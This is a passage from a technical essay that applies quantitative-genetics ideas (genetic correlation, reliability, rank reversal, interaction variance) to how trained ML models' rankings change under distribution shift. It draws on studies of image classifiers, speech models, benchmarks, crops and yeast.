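Jordan's larger sample allows a clearer estimate for ResNet-18. Across 1,000 runs, the correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was not statistically significant, so it was probably no larger than about 0.06. If the reliabilities are 0.08 for ImageNet and, as for ResNet-50, roughly 0.4 for ObjectNet, the corrected correlation is at most about 0.34, and its interval ends below 0.7. A moderate r_g is still possible, but a value near 1 is unlikely.

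Correlations between two shifted tests are easier to interpret, because the runs really differ on both. Accuracies on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet had a correlation of only about 0.03. Even if both reliabilities were as low as 0.4, the corrected value would be only 0.08, so the low correlation is good evidence that the two abilities are nearly independent. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R had the highest correlation of any pair, about 0.37, and Jordan suggests that this is because both contain many sketches.

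An engineer can therefore get a usable answer from existing tests about whether the runs that handle sketches well also handle odd viewpoints well. It is much harder to find out whether the runs that are best on ordinary photographs are also best on sketches or odd viewpoints.

If the engineer is going to pick a run by its score on the existing held-out test, the uncorrected correlation describes how well her method works, because the noise will affect her choice too. The corrected correlation describes how well the method could work with a much larger held-out test.

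### How many runs, and how many test items

The geneticist Alan Robertson derived an approximate standard error for r_g in 1959. A common simplified version multiplies 1 − r_g² by a factor that depends on the heritabilities and the design of the trial, so the standard error is zero when r_g is 1, however poor the data. *Statistical Power to Detect Genetic (Co)Variance of Complex Traits Using SNP Data* calls this property unsatisfying, and the formula is especially unhelpful for judging whether r_g is close to 1.

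Bijma and Bastiaansen derived a formula without this fault for traits measured on different relatives, such as the offspring of one bull on two farms. With *N* families and reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the standard error is approximately

√{[1/(R₁R₂) + (1 + 0.5/R₁² + 0.5/R₂² − 2/R₁ − 2/R₂) r_g² + r_g⁴] / (*N* − 1)}

With perfect reliability, this reduces to (1 − r_g²)/√(*N* − 1), the ordinary standard error of a correlation. In simulations of 320 breeding schemes, the formula was off by an average of 3.2%. The largest errors, up to 14%, occurred in schemes where the estimated genetic variance sometimes came close to zero.

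The same algebra applies with independent training runs in place of families if the engineer knows the noise variance well. The next table assumes a true r_g of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.8 on the shifted test.

| Reliability of held-out test | Standard error with 50 runs | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.77 | About 2,900 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | About 680 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | About 190 |
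| 0.8 | 0.14 | About 100 |

The figures in the top row are only a rough guide, because the approximation is poor when the real variance is so small. But a researcher is unlikely to learn much about r_g from 50 runs that nearly tie, and six would be far too few.

Breeders also need large samples to estimate a genetic correlation (r_g). Bijma and Bastiaansen recommend a standard error of at most about 0.05, to distinguish an r_g of 0.9 from one of 0.7, and find that this usually takes more than 100 families. The standard errors of 0.01 that Agha and colleagues report for their tilapia look too small. With the 216 families in India, an r_g of 0.37 would have a standard error of about 0.06 even if the families' genetic values were known perfectly. A pedigree spanning several generations adds information, but probably not enough to reduce the error to 0.01.

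Adding test items is often more efficient than adding runs. ImageNet's ordinary test has 50,000 photographs and, for Jordan's ResNet-18 runs, a reliability of 0.08. Noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of items, so reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take about 550,000 photographs, and reaching 0.8 would take about 2.2 million. Going from 0.08 to 0.5 would reduce the number of runs needed from about 2,900 to about 190. Running a trained classifier on half a million more photographs takes much less compute than training it another 2,700 times, although somebody would have to label the photographs.

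An engineer can also check whether a spread between runs is real by adding test items, because more items can't remove real differences between runs. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test of how a speech model handles different accents from 2,333 clips to 8,998. They measured the ratio of the worst accent group's error rate to the best group's, and the uncertainty in that ratio from the choice of clips fell to one ninth. If the choice of clips had also caused the spread between seeds, that spread should have shrunk too, but its standard deviation only went from 1.27 to 1.22.

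If the engineer is comparing pipelines, seeds are the replicates, and a larger test set soon stops helping. Ginjala and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 0.5 in the same ratio between two systems would take five seeds per system for ethnic groups and 94 for accents. They warn that these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the calculation is based on only six seeds.

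### Signal and noise in language-model benchmarks

Developers of language models have a similar problem when they use small models to decide how to train a large one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) ranked 25 collections of training text by the scores of small models, with 60 million to 750 million parameters, and checked how often pairs of collections kept their order at 1 billion. In the terms of a field trial, each collection is a genotype, model size is the environment, and a pair that changes order is an apparent rank reversal.

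A benchmark's signal was the gap between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the average score. Its noise was the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by their average. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted well how often the order would hold, but the ratio of signal to noise predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks.

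We would expect this from the reliability rule. On a noisy benchmark, small and large models will often disagree about which collection of training text is better, even if the true order never changes. Many reversals on such a benchmark therefore don't by themselves show that the best training text depends on model size.

The signal-to-noise ratio cannot replace reliability when an engineer is choosing among seeds. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, changing only the starting weights in ten and only the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these retrainings (R² = 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). The fluctuation between checkpoints, which the ratio counts as noise, is therefore a proxy for differences between seeds, including any real ones. Counting real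 differences as noise is appropriate for comparing collections of text, but someone choosing among saved models wants to measure them. A benchmark could have an excellent ratio because the 25 collections differ greatly, and still be unable to rank 50 retrainings on one of them.

Some of their remedies could also help with seeds. They obtained better predictions by dropping noisy parts of a benchmark, sometimes more than half of its questions, and by averaging scores over several checkpoints. They also replaced accuracy with measures based on the probability a model assigns to the right text, which can detect a small improvement that doesn't change any answers. But each remedy changes what the engineer is measuring. An average over checkpoints describes a stretch of training rather than the one set of weights she will use, and the r_g for probabilities may differ from the r_g for accuracy.

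## Telling rank reversal from unequal spread

Two models that score exactly the same on a held-out test have no rank order there for a shift to reverse. If one then scores 80% on blurred photographs and the other 86%, their reaction norms start at the same point and spread apart. Underspecification with exactly equal held-out scores is therefore an extreme case of unequal spread.

Real runs only nearly tie, so tiny differences determine whether their lines cross. In Falconer's geometry, the lines of runs that tie exactly meet at the edge of the range between the two environments, and r_g is undefined. Moving the meeting point from just outside that range to just inside it changes r_g from +1 to −1, although the graph hardly changes.

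Models that tie on the held-out test can still change rank from one distribution shift to another. Across Jordan's ResNet-18 runs, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on ObjectNet. If two of those runs have similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, the one that does better on sketches has a nearly even chance of doing worse on odd viewpoints.

### Gene variants that matter in one environment

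Geneticists make the same distinction for single gene variants. Wadgymar, DeMarche and colleagues (2022), in *Local Adaptation*, call a variant conditionally neutral if it gives an advantage where it comes from and does no harm elsewhere. Under antagonistic pleiotropy, a variant helps in one environment and does harm in another. On a graph with one line for each variant, the lines fan out under conditional neutrality and cross under antagonistic pleiotropy.

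The skin-lesion classifiers can show both patterns. When the ink marks and the ragged borders carry the same information, the choice of which to use is conditionally neutral. It matters only at a clinic without ink, and the held-out test can't show which model is better there. When the ink carries extra information, the choice shows antagonistic pleiotropy. A model that uses the ink does better than one that ignores it at a clinic with ink and worse at a clinic without, so the held-out test favours the wrong model for the second clinic.

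In field studies of plants, trade-offs at single locations in the genome seem to be the exception. Lowry, Lovell and colleagues (2019), in *QTL × environment interactions underlie adaptive divergence in switchgrass*, report that only about 18% of the locations in earlier studies had a detectable trade-off. They planted clones of 425 switchgrass plants, all from one four-way cross, at ten sites from Texas to South Dakota. Among the locations whose effects varied by site, only seven had effects that changed direction between sites in the 2017 data. Two locations that influenced plant weight had detectable effects at the six northern sites but not at the four southern ones.

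Bornhofen, Mouritzen and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the genetic basis of yield stability in faba bean*, found a similar pattern in 12 combinations of place and year across Europe. Most of the 43 genetic markers whose effects depended on the environment were conditionally neutral, but 14 associations between a marker and a trait changed direction. Plants with the less common version of one marker, which lies close to a gene for cold resistance, yielded less in Spain but more in Ireland and Germany.

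In yeast, how often genetic effects reverse direction between environments depends on which variants researchers examine. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* describes 1,005 strains from a single cross, grown in 47 environments. On average, 58% of the genome locations that affected growth in two environments had different effects in each, mostly without a change of direction. *Genotype-Environment Interactions Reveal Causal Pathways That Mediate Genetic Effects on Phenotype* found only two reversals of direction in a cross tested in 26 environments. But *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* also covers thousands of mutations in 21 yeast genes, tested in four environments. Of the mutations that were beneficial in at least one environment, 70.3% were harmful in at least one other.

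The 70.3% figure applies only to mutations already found to be beneficial in at least one environment. Most new mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so one that helps in a particular environment could easily be harmful in another. By contrast, the variants in a cross between two existing strains have already survived natural selection.

Trade-offs are also harder to detect than conditional neutrality because, as *Biotic interactions promote local adaptation to soil in plants* points out, a trade-off has to be statistically significant in two environments. Suppose a variant helps at one site and harms at another, and a trial has an independent 50% chance of detecting each effect. The trial will find both effects 25% of the time and only one of them 50% of the time, so two thirds of the trade-offs that show up at all will look like conditional neutrality. Similarly, a held-out test with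 too few items can make a real crossing look like a fan.

This bias probably doesn't explain the whole pattern in switchgrass. Lowry and colleagues expected strong trade-offs to produce a negative genetic correlation for plant weight between some sites, but every pair of sites had a strong positive correlation. That result doesn't depend on which individual effects reached significance.

Genotypes can change rank even if none of their variants involves a trade-off. Suppose genotype A has a variant that adds 4 cm only in moist soil, and genotype C has one that adds 6 cm only in dry soil. A is taller in moist soil and C is taller in dry soil, but a plant with both variants would match the taller one in each. Wadgymar and colleagues describe a real case in *Boechera stricta*, a wild relative of mustard. At some genome locations, the Montana variant did better in Montana and no worse in Colorado,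 while at others the Colorado variant did better in Colorado and no worse in Montana. So if two trained models change rank between sketches and odd viewpoints, this doesn't prove that a model has to give up one ability to gain the other.

### Splitting the interaction variance

The geneticist Alan Robertson split the interaction between two environments, for a whole set of genotypes, into a part from unequal spread and a part from imperfect correlation. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be a genotype's true values in the two environments, each measured from that environment's average. If the reaction norms are parallel, *g*₁ equals *g*₂ for every genotype. Otherwise, a genotype's value differs from its own average across the two environments by (*g*₁ − *g*₂)/2 in environment 1 and by −(*g*₁ − *g*₂)/2 in environment 2.

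The squares of these two departures add up to (*g*₁ − *g*₂)²/2. Averaged over all genotypes, this gives the interaction variance, which is half the variance of *g*₁ − *g*₂. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations in the two environments and *r* is the correlation between them, then

interaction variance = ½(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r**s*₁*s*₂) = ½(*s*₁ − *s*₂)² + *s*₁*s*₂(1 − *r*)

The spread term, ½(*s*₁ − *s*₂)², is zero when the genotypes vary by the same amount in both environments. The correlation term, *s*₁*s*₂(1 − *r*), is zero when *r* is 1. If the genotypes tie exactly in environment 1, *s*₁ is zero, so the correlation term is also zero and the whole interaction comes from unequal spread.

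The 50 retrained ResNet-50 classifiers come close to this extreme, with standard deviations of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on pixelated ones. The table splits the interaction for three possible correlations. Its last column shows how far above average the run that scores best on ordinary photographs can be expected to score on pixelated ones.

| Correlation | Spread term | Correlation term | Share from unequal spread | Expected advantage when pixelated |
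|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0 | 100% | 5.4 points |
| 0 | 2.65 | 0.24 | 92% | 0 |
| −1 | 2.65 | 0.48 | 85% | −5.4 points |

When the correlation is zero, unequal spread accounts for about nine tenths of the interaction, even though the ranking on ordinary photographs does not help predict the ranking on pixelated ones. The correlation term is small only because *s*₁ is small. Even if the order reversed completely, the spread term would still account for 85% of the interaction.

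The engineer's expected advantage depends instead on *r* and *s*₂. The best of 50 runs is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected advantage under pixelation is *r* × 2.25 × 2.4. She should therefore look at the correlation itself, not its share of the interaction. Removing the noise from the scores would increase the share from unequal spread even further. If the true standard deviation on ordinary photographs is 0.04, that share rises to 97% when the correlation is zero.

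Biologists have found interactions of both kinds. In *Gene-by-Temperature Interactions and Candidate Plasticity Genes for Morphological Traits in Drosophila melanogaster*, Carreira, Imberti and colleagues (2013) raised 42 lines of fruit flies at 17°C and 25°C. The lines differed genetically only in where a piece of DNA had been inserted. For all five body measurements, in both sexes, the correlation term was much larger than the spread term. But for 22 of the lines, the researchers had raised the 25°C flies in separate batches up to six months earlier. They corrected for this with a control line in every batch, but any remaining difference between batches would have lowered the correlation.

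Kraemer, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *Fitness effects of new mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii across two stress gradients*, applied the same formula to green algae and found a pattern closer to unequal spread. Their 29 lines came from two ancestors and had accumulated random mutations for about 1,000 generations. Only the 15 lines from one ancestor showed a significant interaction, and only in salt. For these lines, the spread term grew as the difference in salt concentration increased, while the genetic correlation showed no clear trend. The evidence is modest, because they found no systematic increase in the variation between lines as stress rose.

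A correlation below 1 doesn't prove that any lines cross. Three runs that score 70, 71 and 72 on one test and 50, 55 and 56 on another keep their order, but the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.93.

### What a change of scale can remove

Some reaction norms that fan out on one scale become parallel when researchers measure the trait on another. Suppose one model scores 98% on a clean test and 80% under shift, while another scores 99% and 89%. The gap widens from 1 percentage point to 9. But in both environments, the second model has about twice as many right answers per wrong answer, with 99 against 49 on the clean test and about 8 against 4 under shift. On a log-odds scale, which is the logarithm of that ratio, the gap is about 0.70 in both environments, so the reaction norms are parallel.

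Converting accuracy to a scale such as log-odds cannot remove a crossing. Log-odds always rise with accuracy, so the model with more right answers in an environment still scores higher there. Bančič, Gorjanc and Tolhurst (2024), in *A framework for simulating genotype-by-environment interaction using multiplicative models*, note that changes of rank complicate breeders' decisions more than changes of scale do.

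Switching to log-odds makes little difference for the ResNet-50 runs. The standard deviations become about 0.0055 and 0.15, and the share of the interaction from unequal spread goes from 92% to 93% if the correlation is zero. The fan is therefore not caused by measuring accuracy in percentages. When the two scales disagree, percentage points measure the engineer's potential loss if all errors are equally bad. Log-odds are more useful for asking whether a shift affects good and bad models alike.

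When Kraemer and colleagues measured the relative fitness of algae per unit of time, they found no significant interaction between line and stress. When they measured it per generation, the interaction in salt became significant. Generations take longer under stress, so the same hourly fitness deficit adds up to a larger deficit per generation.

A change of scale can alter the ranking if the trait is a measure of variation. Sae-Lim and colleagues studied both body weight in trout and how uniform it was within families. The genetic correlation between uniformity in fresh water and uniformity in the sea was 0.56 when they used ordinary weights and −0.08 when they used the logarithms of the weights. Logarithms show variation relative to a family's average weight, so the weights in a family of large fish can vary by many grams but only by a small percentage of the average.

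Two fairness measures can also rank the same models differently. Suppose a speech model gets 2% of words wrong for one group of speakers and 4% for another, while a second model gets 10% and 13% wrong. The first model has the smaller difference between groups but the larger ratio, so it is fairer by difference and less fair by ratio. A researcher should choose the measure before looking for rank reversals.

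### How many pairs change order

An engineer usually wants to know how often the better of two models on one test will be the worse one on another. If the true values follow a bivariate normal distribution, the correlation gives the answer:

share of pairs that change order = arccos(*r*)/π

Two runs chosen at random change order between two environments if the first run's value minus the second's is positive in one environment and negative in the other. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation doesn't change its sign, so unequal spread doesn't affect whether the runs change order.

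The scaled difference in environment 2 equals *r* times the scaled difference in environment 1, plus an independent part. If we scale the independent part to the same spread as the difference in environment 1 and plot the two against each other, the points spread evenly in all directions around the origin. The pairs that change order lie in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(*r*). Together the wedges cover 2 arccos(*r*) of the circle's 2π, so a fraction arccos(*r*)/π of the pairs change order.

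| Correlation | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.22 | 43% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 100% |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, one pair in five changes order. Falconer's ten tobacco lines had a correlation of 0.93, so the formula predicts that about 5 of the 45 pairs (12%) would cross, and he counted 7.

These are averages over all pairs, and close pairs change order much more often. With a correlation of 0.8, two runs that differ by 2 standard deviations in environment 1 have a 3% chance of changing order in environment 2, but two that differ by 0.2 standard deviations have a 43% chance. Using results from environment 1 to choose between the top two runs is therefore much riskier than using them to avoid the worst one.

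The formula gives the share of true reversals only if *r* is the true correlation, without noise. The ordinary ImageNet test had a reliability of about 0.08 for Jordan's ResNet-18 runs. Scores on two such tests, with different photographs from the same source, would therefore correlate at about 0.08, and about 47% of pairs would appear to change order without any shift. For the ResNet-50 runs, the observed correlation of 0.22 between ImageNet and ObjectNet corresponds to apparent reversals in 43% of pairs, most of which could come from noise on the ordinary test.

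### Tests for a true crossing

An ordinary test for interaction tests only whether the reaction norms are parallel, so it can give a significant result whether the lines cross or just fan out. To show that lines A and B cross, a researcher needs evidence both that A is higher in one environment and that B is higher in the other.

In 1985 the statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for rank reversal, designed for treatments that might help some groups of patients and harm others. To compare models A and B, the researcher divides the difference between their scores in each environment by its standard error and squares the result. She adds up the squares separately for the environments where A leads and those where B leads, then takes the smaller total. With two environments, that total must exceed 2.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so each model's lead must be more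 than about 1.64 standard errors. With three environments, the threshold is 4.23. The test assumes that errors in different environments are independent, so she should use different photographs in each.

The two kinds of test give different results for Jeong's survival game. If each survival rate came from 20 independent agents, Mistral's 40-point lead over EXAONE as a Citizen would be 3.3 standard errors, and its 5-point deficit as a Merchant would be 0.4. An ordinary test for interaction would give a p-value of about 0.008, but the smaller total in Gail and Simon's test would be 0.17, far below the threshold.

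A crossing is hard to establish when the lead in one condition is small. In the invented example, classifier A led C by only 1 point on 500 ordinary photographs. If A alone was right on 15 of them and C alone on 10, A's lead was 1 standard error. At the same proportions, the engineer would need about 1,350 ordinary photographs for the lead to reach the threshold, however clear C's advantage was under blur.

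Some studies use looser rules. *Yeast Growth Plasticity Is Regulated by Environment-Specific Multi-QTL Interactions* notes that geneticists have no standard way to separate crossings from changes of scale. It classifies genetic effects by whether the estimates overlap when each has a margin of one standard error. If the margins of two equally precise estimates only just fail to overlap, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time.

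Testing many pairs can also produce false crossings. Suppose 50 runs tie exactly in-distribution and differ widely under shift, so that none of the 1,225 pairs truly crosses. In about 5% of the pairs, the run that is worse under shift will have a significant lead on the held-out test by chance, so about 61 pairs would pass Gail and Simon's test. An engineer can guard against this by using half of the test items to find a promising pair and the other half to test it.

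A single striking reversal is weak evidence for the same reason. The best of the speech model's six seeds on audiobooks came last on Common Voice, but there was a one-in-six chance of this even if the two rankings were unrelated. A researcher would probably be just as struck if the worst seed came first, and the chance of at least one of these two reversals is 30%. With ten unrelated stress tests, the chance that the best seed on the ordinary test comes last on at least one is 84%.

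The whole ranking gives better evidence than the best and worst seeds alone. With six seeds, the rank correlation would have to be about −0.89 or lower to be significant at the 5% level. Even that would show only that the observed scores tend to run in opposite directions. To show that one particular seed is truly better than another on audiobooks and worse on Common Voice, the researcher would have to test both saved models again on new recordings from both sources.

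## Comparing many different models instead of retrainings of one

The largest models cost so much to train that a developer usually trains each one only once. Outsiders can't repeat the run with fifty seeds, so they compare the finished model with other models, which differ from it in size, design and training data. A botanist with a single plant from each of many species would be in a similar position. Public retrainings, such as the ten runs of Pythia, are of much smaller models.

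### Correlations between groups and within them

The correlation across different kinds of model can be very different from the correlation across retrainings of one model. Suppose a researcher retrains each of three kinds of image classifier four times. The entries are invented percentages of correct answers, first on ordinary photographs and then on blurred ones.

| Classifier | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
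|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69.9, 47 | 69.9, 53 | 70.1, 47 | 70.1, 53 |
| Medium | 79.9, 59 | 79.9, 65 | 80.1, 59 | 80.1, 65 |
| Large | 89.9, 71 | 89.9, 77 | 90.1, 71 | 90.1, 77 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.96 over all twelve runs, but exactly zero among the four retrainings of any one classifier. The ordinary test is therefore reliable for choosing between a small and a large classifier, but it doesn't help in choosing among the four retrainings of the large one, even though their scores under blur differ by up to 6 points.

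The covariance over all the runs is the covariance of the three classifiers' averages, which is 80 here, plus the average covariance within each classifier, which is 0. If the retrainings that did better on ordinary photographs always did worse under blur, the average covariance within each classifier would be −0.3, and the overall correlation would still be 0.95. The correlation across different models can therefore be high even if the retrainings of each model completely reverse rank.

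The image classifiers from the seed studies show a similar contrast. BiT beat ResNet-50 by about 10 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 26 on ObjectNet, but among the ResNet-50 retrainings the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.22. Noise may explain much of that low correlation. It matters far less when models differ by tens of points, because reliability is then close to 1.

A researcher who retrains each of many designs a few times can estimate both correlations by including one term for the design and another for the run in the mixed model. A researcher with only one run of each design can't estimate the second correlation.

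### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, the best-known comparison of different models, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually had higher accuracy under distribution shift too. This held for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for satellite images, for wildlife photographs and for a synthetic pose-estimation test. It also held when the models differed in architecture, training settings, amount of training data or length of training.

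The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a dataset in which models look for tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on normally distributed data, where the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the covariance of the inputs.

The points lie close to a straight line only on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. It stretches differences near 100%, where a gain of 1 percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

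In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) recount an earlier explanation by Mania and Sra. On this account, many of the shifted examples could also have appeared in the ordinary test, and a more accurate model rarely fails on an example that a less accurate one gets right. If both conditions hold, the model that is more accurate on the ordinary test (in-distribution, or ID) will usually also be more accurate on the shifted examples (out-of-distribution, or OOD).

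### Effective robustness

In 2020, Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. In this invented example, the line runs one probit unit below where the two accuracies would be equal.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness |
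|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 84.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| E | 93.3 | 69.1 | 75.0 | +5.9 |
| F | 97.7 | 84.1 | 80.0 | −4.1 |

D has an effective robustness of zero even though it loses 34 points. F has the lowest effective robustness of the three but the best accuracy under shift, so an engineer who wants the most correct answers should choose F. Effective robustness is more useful for finding out whether a training method helps under shift beyond what it adds to ordinary accuracy.

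Effective robustness also measures genotype-by-environment interaction. Every model on this line loses one probit unit under shift, so the models' reaction norms are parallel on the probit scale, and the norm of a model off the line isn't parallel to them. If the line had a slope of 2, the models on it would spread further apart under shift without changing rank. Effective robustness excludes that difference in spread and measures only the part of the interaction that comes from imperfect correlation.

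With one run of each model, we can't tell how much of a model's distance from the line comes from its seed. The seed's effect depends on the shift. The ResNet-50 retrainings varied so much on pixelated photographs that a single run could easily land 3 points above the line by luck, but they hardly varied on ObjectNet.

Where a model falls relative to the line also depends on when it is measured. Teney and colleagues report that Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained models rise above the line early in fine-tuning, because their accuracy under shift improves faster at first, and return to it by the end.

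### Falling lines in tumour detection

Wenzel and colleagues compared many fine-tuned models on a wider range of datasets and found that accuracy under shift rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy on only some of the datasets. Teney and colleagues sort the possible patterns as follows, with in-distribution accuracy on the x-axis and accuracy under shift on the y-axis.

| Pattern | Interpretation |
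|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift |
| Vertical line | Underspecification |
| Flat line at low accuracy | Shift too severe for anything to transfer |
| No clear trend | Underspecification in a task that is also hard to learn |
| Falling line | High in-distribution accuracy conflicts with accuracy under shift |

Wenzel and colleagues never found a negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Teney and colleagues found one in Camelyon17, one of the datasets in that study. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes over the data, with ten seeds each. This gave 1,000 models. For nearly all ten networks, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy on data from the new hospital.

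The models' in-distribution accuracies differed little, so Teney and colleagues also trained 24,000 models with a method that pushes each copy of the last layer to rely on different features. These models covered a wider range of accuracies, which made the falling trend obvious. A rising trend also appeared, which suggests that as a model fits the training hospitals more closely, its accuracy at the new hospital improves up to a point and then declines.

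When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, the falling lines disappeared and a vertical one remained. The networks differed so much in overall accuracy at the new hospital that pooling them hid the trend within each. This is a real case where comparing groups would miss a relationship within them.

But the trend came mostly from the number of passes, and the ten retraining seeds made little difference. The experiment shows that training the last layer for longer can trade one kind of accuracy for the other, not that the seeds that do best in-distribution do worst under shift. The 24,000 additional models show that such a trade-off is possible, but not how often it would arise in ordinary training.

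Falling lines can arise when a feature improves predictions in training but worsens them under shift, like the ink marks that carry information beyond the lesion's appearance. Teney and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, adding such a feature always reduces in-distribution error but can raise or lower error under shift.

### Noisy labels

Wrong labels in the training data can also make the correlation between the two accuracies negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, first showed this with coloured handwritten digits. Networks had to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and colour was an imperfect clue to the answer in training and a weaker one in the shifted test. The researchers mislabelled some training digits and trained each network until it matched every training label, including the wrong ones. Across models, the two accuracies rose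 together when few labels were wrong, but one fell as the other rose when many were.

They then trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to what each image showed.

| Training | Relationship between the two accuracies |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, learned perfectly | Positive |
| Noisy labels, learned perfectly | Negative |
| Noisy labels, not learned perfectly | Positive but weaker |

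The misleading clue therefore caused the reversal only when the models also memorised the wrong labels, and stopping training early prevented the reversal. The experiment shows a possible effect of label noise, but the noise rate was 0.5, far higher than in a carefully labelled dataset, so the effect may not be typical.

To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant details that happen to distinguish that example. Suppose a linear classifier gets an answer right by a margin of 2 and puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 irrelevant features. If a shift moves each feature by 0.5 on average in the harmful direction, and each also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the margin falls by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and about 99.9% of such answers flip. With 25 irrelevant features, the margin falls by 1.25 on average and only about 7% flip.

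Sanyal and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. In their simulations, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy with or without label noise. When labels were noisy, however, more data lowered accuracy under shift, because a larger dataset contains more errors to memorise.

### Subsets where better models do worse

The line can also rise for a whole test set while falling for some groups of examples within it. If each extra point of in-distribution accuracy raises accuracy by 2 points on 60% of patients and lowers it by 1 point on the other 40%, the average still rises by 0.8 points.

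Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm to look for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy. The table gives the largest subset they list with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

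| Shifted data | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
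| Wildlife photographs | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Smaller subsets often gave much stronger results. For 30,000 of the chest X-rays, both the ordinary and the rank correlation were −0.99.

Salaudeen and colleagues say using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. That is true for the chest X-rays, but not for the sketches or hospital 5. In a subset of 1,000 images from hospital 5, the ordinary correlation was −0.83 and the rank correlation was 0.35. A few models with extreme scores probably produced the negative correlation, so it is poor evidence of rank reversal.

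### Could the search create the effect?

A search like this can produce a negative correlation even when there is no real relationship. Suppose 100 models answer 2,000 questions by coin toss. On about half the questions, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy will happen to do slightly worse. If a researcher keeps only those 1,000 questions, the models' scores on them will correlate with in-distribution accuracy at about −0.93. For 100 new models, the expected correlation on the same questions would be zero.

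Salaudeen and colleagues therefore checked their subsets on separate models. They ran the search on 60% of the models, used another 20% to choose settings, and calculated the reported correlations on the rest. Chance patterns like those in the coin-toss example would not reappear in the remaining models.

The remaining models could still resemble the ones in the search, since a pool might contain dozens of versions of one architecture. So the researchers also grouped the models by architecture family (ResNets and vision transformers, for example), then searched with some families and checked with others. The negative correlations became weaker but didn't disappear. They illustrate this with the chest X-rays, which also gave the strongest result in the main experiment.

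They also compared other ways of choosing examples. Random subsets kept a positive correlation. The examples least like the training data, as measured with CLIP (a separate image model), generally did too. The examples that most models got wrong usually gave a correlation near zero, which the researchers take as evidence that the search wasn't just finding hard or mislabelled cases.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks. If nearly every model fails on the hardest examples, scores on those examples hardly vary and can't correlate with anything. On a moderately hard example with a wrong label, however, better models could score worse because they would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. New models would show the same pattern, so checking with separate models wouldn't reveal the error. Label errors alone are unlikely to explain a subset of 30,000 X-rays, but they may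 contribute.

Of the chosen X-rays, 39% had no abnormal finding, compared with 38% of the full set. The search therefore did not collect normal X-rays disproportionately, which it could have done if better models were just less likely to label any X-ray normal.

The evidence that the subsets are meaningful groups is mixed. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance, even though the algorithm chose each one separately. One category of pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs, was more common in the chosen X-rays than in the full set (68% versus 61%). But when the researchers asked AI models to describe how the chosen images differed, the answers were unreliable. A stronger test would be to define a group in advance, such as patients with pleural disease, and check new patients from another hospital.

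Even a real reversal depends on the pool of models, because the same examples can give correlations of opposite sign in two groups of models. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested the chosen subsets on vision-language models that had no specific training for these tasks. The correlations were positive in every dataset they report, from 0.62 to 1.00. These models may have seen both sets of images in training, or neither, so the result doesn't show that they are robust.

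The wording of the main claim also varies between versions of the paper. In one version, the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of combining different examples. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings uses the weaker "can be", which fits the evidence better.

### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

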